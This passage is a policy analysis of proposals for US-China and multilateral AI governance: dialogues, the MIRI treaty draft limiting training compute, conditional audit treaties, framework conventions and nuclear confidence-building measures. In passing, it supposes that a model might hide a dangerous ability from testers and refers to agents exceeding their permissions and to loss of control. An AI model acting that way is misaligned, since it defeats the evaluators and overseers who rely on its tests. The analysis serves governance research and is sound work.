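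At the UN Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House, this would include common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and test methods that work in several languages. Another speaker argued for a similar "minimum practical compatibility", provided that countries could introduce it at their own pace (United Nations). The Dialogue is well suited to this work, which requires no access to secret models and benefits from the participation of many countries.

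No multilateral forum has the right to examine a model before release, so the network's members depend on national arrangements with companies. In the United States, the government's testing centre has agreements with several developers, and an executive order of June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access. Tanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the two will connect. An American tester might therefore join an international exercise without knowing what other parts of the government have learned about a model.

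No forum specifies what should happen when a model fails a safety test. The institutes can report a dangerous capability and the panel can describe it, but only the company or a national government can stop the model's release. The SI Dialogue may let the United States and China compare test methods, though Bessent has not described any shared threshold for withholding a model.

### Do many forums encourage experiment or help states avoid commitments?

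Some researchers see the variety of forums as an advantage. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes. According to Guey and colleagues, a related paper by the three found that fragmentation has real drawbacks, but that competing forums can experiment and adapt. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider the present institutions weak, but see strengthening them as the most realistic course while the major powers compete.

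The testing institutes are an example of a successful experiment. A couple of governments tried the idea, and others adopted it without waiting for the General Assembly. The Bletchley report also showed that scientists from rival countries could produce a common assessment before the UN set up a panel to do something similar.

The objection to having several forums is that governments can choose the one with the fewest obligations. In February 2026 the United States voted against the UN panel. In June it and 34 other countries issued a statement promoting a pro-growth approach to AI. China supports the UN's work and is also building its own organisation. Both countries can cite plenty of international activity without having accepted a limit on any model.

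A single forum would not necessarily have changed this. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons includes nearly all the military powers, yet its members could not agree to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. At the military AI summits, the United States and China endorsed a general text in 2023 but declined a more specific one in 2026. A new American administration probably explains part of that change, but the number of forums does not, since both texts came from the same series of meetings.

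Having many forums does make refusal less noticeable, and small countries cannot afford to send specialists to all of them. As a remedy, the UN has proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Chatham House thinks this could help countries outside the US-China rivalry make their rules compatible, but sees no way for it to bind either power. Several speakers at the July meeting thought American participation would improve any forum's chances, and they expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

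The case for experiment also depends on how much harm a failed attempt can do. If two groups of institutes try different tests and one set works poorly, the institutes can drop it. A limit on AI training that covers only some countries is riskier to try, because companies could move their training to a country the limit doesn't cover.

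## Proposals for one overarching AI agreement or forum

Some researchers want a single agreement that eventually covers every state, partly because a limit on AI training is easier to evade if some countries with large data centres stay outside it. Others want a permanent forum where senior officials can deal with several AI risks at once. The main proposals are a standing dialogue with working groups, one comprehensive treaty, and a framework convention with protocols.

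Researchers who draw on arms control have mostly borrowed from finished treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the INF Treaty, START and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons among the models that writers on military AI have used. The format of the 1985 Geneva talks, with one delegation divided into three groups, seems to have attracted less interest. The closest current equivalent is probably a plan by Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism.

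### A permanent dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Bishop proposed a Strategic AI Dialogue between the United States and China, though he doubted that it was politically feasible. He drafted the plan with an AI model called Astra.

The dialogue would meet for two days four times a year, usually in Geneva. Bessent and He would lead it and attend at least two of the meetings, while Kratsios would coordinate much of the American technical work. Senior officials would negotiate proposals for the two leaders to approve, and working groups of specialists would continue studying particular risks between meetings. Bishop wants senior leaders because earlier US-China dialogues were eventually left to lower-level officials who lacked the authority to make decisions.

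Besides the Treasury, he lists 17 American agencies or groups of agencies that might take part, and 15 Chinese ones. They include both countries' armed forces and China's security ministries, because he thinks civilian regulators alone could not deal with some of the most serious risks. AI companies would advise their governments but would not negotiate.

The first agenda would cover nuclear command, biological threats, the safety of advanced models, incident notification, cyber risks, crime, financial stability and job losses. Bishop limits the dialogue to dangers that threaten both countries and that neither can prevent alone. He prefers this to negotiating comprehensive rules because two rivals don't need a shared regulatory philosophy or much trust to agree that a catastrophe would be bad for both. He expects them to keep competing over chips and computing infrastructure, which are not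 on his list of initial subjects, so his forum would cover evaluation and military use together but mostly exclude compute.

The working groups would be loosely linked. Bishop wants "narrowly tailored bilateral understandings", so the biology group could finish its work while the nuclear group was stuck. But every group would depend on the same two leaders, who also run the trade talks. If a fight over tariffs led them to cancel a meeting, all the groups would have to wait for decisions.

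Bishop considers the connection to economic policy an advantage because it gives the talks political weight. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) instead argues against any package deal. It argues that safety talks should be kept separate from the economic contest because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Its aim is more modest than Bishop's, which is for each government to know enough about what the other fears and is doing in response that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless speed.

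Events so far slightly favour Bishop. Bessent and He already lead the SI Dialogue, their first session produced an incident channel within days, and Beijing did not walk out over the new chip rule in November. The record is short, though, and a serious breakdown in the trade truce would be a much harder test. Bishop's plan would mainly add a fixed calendar, permanent working groups and officials from the military and security services. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the September arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and Bishop's dialogue would probably start without them too.

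Deciding who speaks for each country on evaluation could be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or holding talks with China on reducing the risks. China's agencies are divided too. A forum led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier could force the agencies on each side to settle on a position. But each delegation could also spend much of its time negotiating internally, especially if dozens of agencies expect a seat.

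### What a military working group could discuss

A military group could start from the recommendations that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. News coverage presented their ideas together, but the article offers separate American and Chinese perspectives. Neither government has endorsed it.

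According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and he would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

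Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy. Bessent has given several versions of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, which shows why a shared definition matters.

Jiang also recommends a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has questioned how useful the existing military hotline is, since Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A cyber exchange between automated systems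 could be over by then. Senior leadership of the kind Bishop proposes might help the two countries agree on procedures in advance, but it would not ensure that officers answer the hotline.

### One treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed of these proposals is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define this as an AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers could develop the technology safely, potentially for decades.

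Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections of suspected violations. A technical body would maintain a list of approved training methods and recommend changes, which the council could veto. Other powerful states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Unless the rules allowed one member to act alone, a council of two would need both governments to agree on every decision.

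The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP, and prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. These limits are strict even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the agreement would prohibit a developer from repeating that run.

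Inspectors cannot count computing operations from outside a building, so the verification system would track AI chips. Governments would find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. The largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, equivalent to 16 H100s, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to any larger cluster.

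The chip limit protects the upper limit on training well, but a small unmonitored cluster could still complete a run that should have had approval. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running nonstop at that speed, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and in practice probably twice as long. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

The draft would also limit research, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea but necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research. Governments would monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which seems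 much less reliable than counting chips because a new algorithm can fit on a laptop.

Military AI falls under the agreement when it involves large-scale training. The main article forbids parties to develop superintelligence "by any means", and the definition of a monitored chip cluster depends on its size, regardless of who owns it. The agreement probably has to cover military clusters, since a military data centre closed to inspectors would be an obvious place to hide a banned training run. Governments would still need separate rules for military use, because the training limits do not cover who may authorise a strike, and an autonomous drone can run on a small model well below those limits.

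The United States and China would join first. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect the two governments to bring in most other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. States that refused would lose access to chips and could face sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could disrupt the project.

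These parts depend on each other. Without chip tracking, nobody could check compliance with the training limits, and without the research restrictions the limits would gradually lose their effect. If negotiations on one part failed, the rest would offer much less protection.

Even so, Scher and colleagues think different agreements would probably cover different measures. They put all the measures into a single draft to show what a halt would require. Their example is nuclear weapons, where governments negotiated the IAEA's statute, the NPT and START separately over several decades. They also propose adopting the measures in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding limits as political support grows.

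The staged approach is more realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with their warnings about delay. They argue that chips will become harder to find as more people own them, and that governments may build secret facilities. A five-year first stage could therefore make the later stages much harder. Starting with a register of chips would reduce this problem, because a register is useful even before anyone agrees on a limit.

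### Why compute limits and model tests need each other

The best technical argument for negotiating compute and evaluation together is that each makes up for a weakness in the other. A FLOP limit applies to the computation used to train a model, but what a model can do with a given amount of training computation keeps changing. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model trained at the upper limit.

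| Years after the limit takes effect | FLOP needed for the same ability | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | At the upper limit |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |

If research continued at this pace, a model of that ability would no longer have to be reported to authorities after a little over four years. The computation needed could also fall in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

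The MIRI draft relies on research restrictions to stop this decline. A treaty without them would have to lower its limits regularly, and the parties would need test results to decide by how much. Suppose only models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP could help a novice make a biological weapon, and testers later found the same ability in models trained with a third as much compute. The parties would have evidence for a lower limit. Without such tests, they would have to argue about trends each time they revised the limit.

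Testing also depends on compute records. Testers can examine only the models they receive, so a government could submit a weaker model and keep its best one secret. Records of chip use could expose this by showing a large training run that did not match any submitted model. Testers could also use the records to see when a new model was coming and prepare tests before the developer wanted to release it.

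Timing is another reason to have both training limits and tests. Testers can find a dangerous ability only after the model that has it exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, the speaker compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog without knowing where the edge is. A training limit can stop a run before it begins. But it also stops harmless runs and may miss abilities that come from letting a finished model spend longer on each problem, and tests can help with both problems.

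This argument applies to limits on training and is weaker for lighter measures. Two countries could compare their safety tests without a chip register, as long as they did not use the results to prove that no other model existed.

### Pausing only when the tests call for it

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would require audits of developers that exceed a set amount of training compute, without imposing an immediate ban. The audits would cover the developers' models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

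Under this proposal, compute is used to select the models that receive close attention, and evaluations determine whether work on them can continue. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is might both sign, since one would expect the pause to come soon and the other would expect never to need it. Under the MIRI draft, governments would instead accept the halt before they agree on the danger.

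The drawback is that the hardest decision comes later, when a company has already spent heavily on the model and a rival may be close behind. If the institutes could not agree on what counts as unacceptable, the audits would continue but would not stop any model. Scher and colleagues would object that no one can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Testing at intervals during training would catch some problems earlier, though a model might still hide an ability or gain one between tests.

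The existing network of institutes would also need major changes to take on this role, since China is not a member and the network has no power over companies. A conditional treaty could begin with the countries already in the network, but the American government would find it hard to accept a pause that did not apply to Chinese developers. As in the MIRI draft, a decision to pause would not settle how armed forces may use the models that pass.

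### Can states count and cap AI?

Some American defence analysts reject the comparison with arms control. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in Virginia, accused Washington and Beijing of a "category error" for treating AI, in policies published a year earlier, as a class of weapons that they could count and cap. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability and thinks the real contest is over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent.

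This is a good argument against counting AI models, which anyone can copy. It is less convincing against the MIRI draft, which counts chips, one of the inputs on the institute's list. Chips are physical, expensive and specialised, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them. Talent is harder to count, and the institute's objection is much stronger against the draft's restrictions on research.

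A second objection concerns China's motives. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in the National Institute for Public Policy's journal, argue that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. The institute adds that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information.

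Scher and colleagues, however, expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject a system based on voluntary declarations. Trust matters less than whether inspectors would catch a violation early enough for others to respond. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, which means a country that openly abandoned the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time in exchange for a less drastic agreement.

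### A framework convention with protocols

Villalobos and Maas would put AI under a framework convention instead of a single detailed treaty. They favour a hybrid that has a wide scope but sets specific obligations from the start on subjects where states already agree. The table shows how governments might divide the three subjects under such a convention, using measures from the other proposals.

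| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Main convention | Shared aims and definitions, regular meetings of the parties, a scientific body, a duty to report serious incidents, and procedures for adding protocols |
| Compute protocol | Chip register, training limits and inspections |
| Evaluation protocol | Common tests, access for testers, and the steps that follow a failed test |
| Military protocol | Human control of nuclear decisions, protection of nuclear command systems from AI-enabled attack, and a hotline |
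| Technical annexes | FLOP thresholds, chip specifications and other details that need frequent updates |

The duty to report incidents could go in the main text because governments are already discussing it. Training limits would have to wait for a protocol, since almost no government has endorsed one. Putting the numbers in annexes would let experts update them without a new treaty. The MIRI draft would also use annexes. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

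Any state could join the main convention first, including the many that have no advanced chips but worry about misuse. The United States and China could then negotiate the compute protocol in a smaller group. If the military talks stalled, the other negotiations could continue, much as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can adopt a protocol on one type of weapon without agreeing on the rest.

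The compute and evaluation protocols are harder to separate if the first sets training limits and the second determines when those limits change. States could strictly link these two, so that neither takes effect without the other, and leave the military protocol independent. A simple agreement on common tests could still start earlier by itself.

The main risk is that the major powers join the convention and then decline every protocol with serious duties. The CCW requires each new party to accept at least two protocols. An AI convention could copy this rule, but a state could still choose the two easiest. Governments could instead reserve a benefit, such as access to shared computing, for members of the compute protocol. The process could also take a long time, since states would have to ratify the convention and then each protocol. Matz-Lück's warning that a parent treaty does not make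 protocols easier to negotiate seems particularly relevant to training limits, because governments disagree about whether such limits are needed at all.

### Doubts about a sweeping agreement

Few people close to the talks expect a comprehensive agreement soon. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* quotes Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, as saying in May 2026 that American policymakers showed almost no support even for formal discussions with China on AI governance. The two governments announced the SI Dialogue four months later, so official attitudes can change quickly. But agreeing to exchange views is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into a country's data centres.

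ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a wide gap between the AI safety community and former officials who have negotiated with China. It is sceptical of "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. It recommends starting with the most manageable subjects, perhaps with working groups on one or two of them.

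Some Chinese experts give similar advice. AI Safety in China, a newsletter summarising Chinese experts' commentaries, quotes a researcher at Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy who called a sweeping framework for US-China cooperation "unrealistic". She suggested technical exchanges on evaluation, exercises based on possible AI emergencies, work on common terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao has proposed extending the two countries' commitment on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers.

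These steps closely resemble the first stage of the MIRI plan, which also begins with transparency and confidence-building. The two camps disagree mainly about where the steps should lead. Former negotiators tend to value a modest agreement that both governments will keep. Even if the hotline worked well, Scher and colleagues would consider the same agreement a failure if companies went on to build superintelligence.

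Evaluation would be a reasonable place for either camp to start, and it needs improvement. According to The Korea Times, Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that only five of the country's ten leading developers had reported safety test results alongside any model release in the past year. Chinese officials would have to persuade the other five to report results before a full set could be shared.

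## Proposals for separate or layered AI tracks

Most writers on US-China AI talks want something smaller than a comprehensive treaty. Their proposals range in ambition from talks that produce no agreement on limits to four institutions that decide who can buy AI chips. Several of these plans assume that a small start will make a larger agreement possible, but the history of earlier US-Soviet and US-China channels only partly supports that assumption.

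### Talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street the week before the May 2026 summit, supports regular talks, voluntary norms and a crisis channel. It opposes binding limits because of what happened to two earlier treaties.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI treaty would have both problems. The number of parameters a model has, meaning the numbers it learns in training, is a poor measure of what it can do, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks the same as one that follows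 them.

But the lessons of the two treaties differ. The other naval powers could see that Japan had left the naval treaty and could respond, even if they started late. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, which is as much an argument for inspections as against treaties. The INF Treaty allowed inspections, and Washington and Moscow destroyed the missiles it banned. R Street also says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses chips in that role.

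The Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, R Street's preferred model, was set up by an agreement signed in 1963. Lawfare recommends that agreement as a model for AI because a similar one would let the two countries avoid the subject of chip controls. R Street's evidence supports refusing to sign limits that nobody can check, but not rejecting all agreements.

### Experts who compare methods but do not bargain

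*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that US and Chinese government technical specialists meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. They would start with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify.

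The specialists would not negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, under which neither country makes its own safety measures depend on the other's. They interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the same way. In their view, each government had its own reasons for wanting humans to keep control, and the two negotiated only the announcement's timing and setting.

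Parallel action works for measures that a country would want anyway. The United States benefits from checking whether a model can help terrorists make a pathogen, even if China doesn't. But if an American company needed six months to fix a dangerous model, Washington might insist on the delay only if Chinese companies also waited, and parallel action rules out that bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might follow once the governments trust each other more. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the talks require mutual self-interest rather than trust.

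MacCarthy and Schonander's main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, which they think went wrong because American technical experts faced Chinese political officials. Asia Society describes both teams as generalists. If so, the meeting is weak evidence of how talks between qualified experts would go. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices in the SI Dialogue could provide better evidence. If both governments send specialists and the discussion still turns to chips, the choice of delegates was probably not the main problem.

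Negotiators may find it hard to keep access to models off the agenda. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers think they need access to a system to assess its safety properly, which officials in Washington can easily take as a request for sensitive technology. In July 2026 the US government still restricted Mythos 5, an advanced Anthropic model, to approved American users.

### Preventing misunderstandings

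Erica Lonergan writes in War on the Rocks that it is more useful to judge the SI Dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures than as arms control. They would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, but they might make the United States or China less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. She notes that both governments worry about AI's influence on nuclear decisions, while China also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule. A chatbot that spread criticism of the party might therefore count as a security incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

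The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) reviewed past confidence-building measures and found that successful ones had been rare. It saw promise in measures that governments could verify and that built on existing rules for safety at sea and in the air. Those rules are decades old, and nothing comparable exists for AI agents.

Negotiators could begin by agreeing on terms. CISS, the security research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests using the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. It would start with misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and biology. China already has its own system for grading AI risks, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025. The system covers loss of control as well as weapons, and Asia Society considers it a natural reference document for technical talks.

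Shared terms can also hide a disagreement, as Shultz and Gromyko's formula did in 1985. The two governments could check for this by separately grading the same real incident, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. If one called it a serious loss of control and the other an ordinary security failure, they would know they did not yet mean the same thing by their shared terms.

### Starting with AI and nuclear weapons

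In November 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might be easier to reach than other AI or nuclear agreements. Nuclear diplomacy is in poor shape. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference that spring ended without an agreed document. AI has more political momentum than nuclear diplomacy, and Perry World House hopes nuclear risk reduction can "piggyback" on it.

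It also answers two common objections. The first is that AI changes too quickly for an agreement to stay useful. Perry World House replies that the important limit is how fast armed forces can absorb the technology, and that they do so much more slowly. The second is that private companies develop most AI. Perry World House accepts that this creates uncertainty, but points out that some commercial standards and testing practices are already public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme. The first reply is convincing for nuclear command systems, which change slowly, but less so for cyber tools that could attack those systems, since an intelligence agency might start using a new one within weeks.

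The main precedent is the 2024 statement, and its value is disputed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi could agree easily because neither would have let AI decide on a launch. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which favours military AI talks, says the statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy". Both may be right. If so, officials needed a year to agree on a statement that required no concessions from either leader, which is discouraging for any agreement that would require real ones.

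Perry World House wants to consider how armed forces use AI in their daily work, as well as in the launch decision. For example, a system that sorts satellite data could give a false warning, and a president could then base a fully human decision on it. Rules for checking such warnings would add to the 2024 statement, but they would require each side to discuss how its warning systems work.

Nuclear disputes could also spread to the AI talks. American concern about China's growing arsenal helped prevent an extension of New START. If the SI Dialogue takes up nuclear weapons, the United States may also want to discuss the size of China's arsenal, and China may refuse.

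### Why each side lacks a single counterpart

Technical talks need people who understand AI models and can commit their governments. Asia Society calls the shortage of such people the "expertise-authority gap". It identifies five functions that a government has to combine, and finds that neither country has a single institution that performs all five.

| Function | Main American bodies | Main Chinese bodies |
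|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| National security | National Security Agency, National Cyber Director | Security ministries, armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry, state planning commission |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
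| Political approval | White House | Xi and senior party leaders |

CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its test results. The Energy Department and its laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. Bessent is close to the president, but his staff is small and his department has little experience of AI.

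China's Foreign Ministry represents the country on AI but cannot direct the security services, economic planners or armed forces. The Cyberspace Administration decides which generative AI services can operate, though it mainly regulates online content and data. CAISI's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes. The association does not test models itself, but several members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

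If American testers found that a Chinese model gave useful instructions for making a biological weapon, they could explain the problem to the Shanghai laboratory, but the laboratory could not order the developer to fix it. Bessent could raise the matter with He Lifeng, who would have to persuade officials outside his area of trade and finance. The warning might eventually reach the right person, but nobody has worked out in advance how it would get there.

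For this reason, Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to develop over at least one to two years. Diplomats and security officials would supervise expert bodies that compare evaluations. The governments would also agree on narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cyber and biological misuse. The talks would extend to loss of control or self-improving AI only in the most optimistic case.

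In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a similar structure in more detail. A coordinating group would lead subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cyber specialists. They would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review each incident afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, so a drone accident would not need a new hotline.

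Asia Society's best evidence that institutions matter is the collapse of the 2024 channel when the American administration changed. It attributes the collapse mainly to the lack of technical bodies with authority over advanced models. But a new president could have abandoned an expert channel just as easily, and China had little reason to continue while the United States refused to discuss chips. Trump and Xi also agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, before either government had solved its bureaucratic problem. Asia Society distinguishes a "channel" from a lasting "process", so a fairer test of its argument is whether the arrangement survives after Bessent and Trump leave office.

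Even well-organised governments would depend on companies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Douglas Shaw, Stephen Herzog and William Potter, Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that governments, AI firms and security experts must shape the technology together before today's choices limit what they can do later. It also points out that a laboratory's decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. This is a good reason to include companies in the technical layer, but they would have a commercial interest in weak rules and might not want to describe a dangerous flaw in front of a rival.

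### Four institutions that depend on each other

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the governance of advanced AI among four institutions.

| Institution | Main job | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators | Assess large training runs, audit data centres and control releases | Control over chips, so that companies have a reason to comply |
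| International AI Agency | Check that national rules meet common standards, and help share AI's benefits | National rules to check |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Allow exports of advanced chips only to countries that the agency certifies | The agency's certificates |
| US-led allied partnership | Train the most advanced models in secure joint facilities | A supply of chips and a way to stop unsafe rival projects |

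Governments could negotiate the first three separately, but each would depend on the others almost as much as the parts of a single treaty do. A country would adopt rules, the agency would certify them, and the certificate would let the country import advanced chips. The threat of losing those imports would give it a reason to keep the rules. Exporters would have no neutral basis for refusing a buyer without the agency, and the agency could report a violation but do little about it if there were no chip agreement.

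Belfield would build each institution in stages. At first, companies would notify their government before a large training run, and later they might need its approval. Exporters would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry, then add random audits. The international agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes and try data-centre inspections last. The allied partnership would seek agreements with adversaries only in its final stage.

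Belfield argues for controlling chips because very few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each product on the main nuclear export-control list. This makes the plan feasible for now, but he accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributing training across many sites reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

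This plan seems better suited to countries that rely on American technology than to China, the main American competitor. The threat of losing imports works only on countries that need them, and China is trying to make its own advanced chips. Beijing would also probably see an American-led partnership, backed by chip controls, as another attempt to contain it.

Belfield also expects the first institutions to create pressure for stronger ones, by closing loopholes and discouraging free-riding. One of his starting points was Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The June 2026 order restored some government access before release, on a voluntary basis, so American policy has not moved steadily in the direction he expected.

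### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Many practical proposals make a similar assumption. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng in Shenzhen that the United States and China might start with farm trade, which he considered much simpler than AI or chips and which "can also build more mutual trust". Carnegie Endowment (2026) has a larger goal for the AI talks, expecting the two countries to build the foundation for a global conversation.

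Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* explains how this might work. One country takes a step that has few drawbacks at home and shows it does not want conflict, the other responds, and both become less fearful. The institute concedes that existing channels have not stopped mistrust from growing.

Missile-launch notifications are probably the best example of a small agreement that spread. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other of ballistic missile launches, and that Washington and Moscow still do. Russia and China later made a similar agreement, as did India and Pakistan, and 145 states have joined a voluntary code with the same purpose, though China has not. The practice outlasted both START and New START, but it never became a limit on missiles. START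 followed in 1991, but negotiators had already written most of it by 1988.

The US-China record is less encouraging. War on the Rocks describes a military maritime agreement in January 1998, a presidential telephone link that April and a defence telephone link in 2008. The Watch reports that the two defence chiefs again agreed to set up military channels in November 2025. Godek and Elmgren use the maritime agreement as their model because it shows that regular talks with a narrow scope can last. They are right, but 27 years of contact did not produce a more ambitious agreement between the two armed forces.

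A larger agreement can also follow a smaller one without resulting from it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months after the 1963 hotline agreement. Both came soon after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments into cooperating. A serious AI accident might similarly lead to both a better hotline and a limit on autonomous agents, even if the hotline did nothing to bring about the limit.

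Some Chinese experts reverse the usual order, in which small agreements lead to better relations. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, argues that any US-China confidence-building measures on AI require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations make the other feel less safe. If she is right, small agreements may be more a sign of improving relations than a cause.

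The reasons people give for supporting modest talks could also make those talks hard to expand. R Street accepts dialogue as long as it never limits American companies. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* suggests starting with incident reporting and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions, but warns that the language of arms control could disguise one-sided limits on China. A promise to keep the talks modest helps them start, but a government that later proposed binding limits would seem to confirm the other side's fears.

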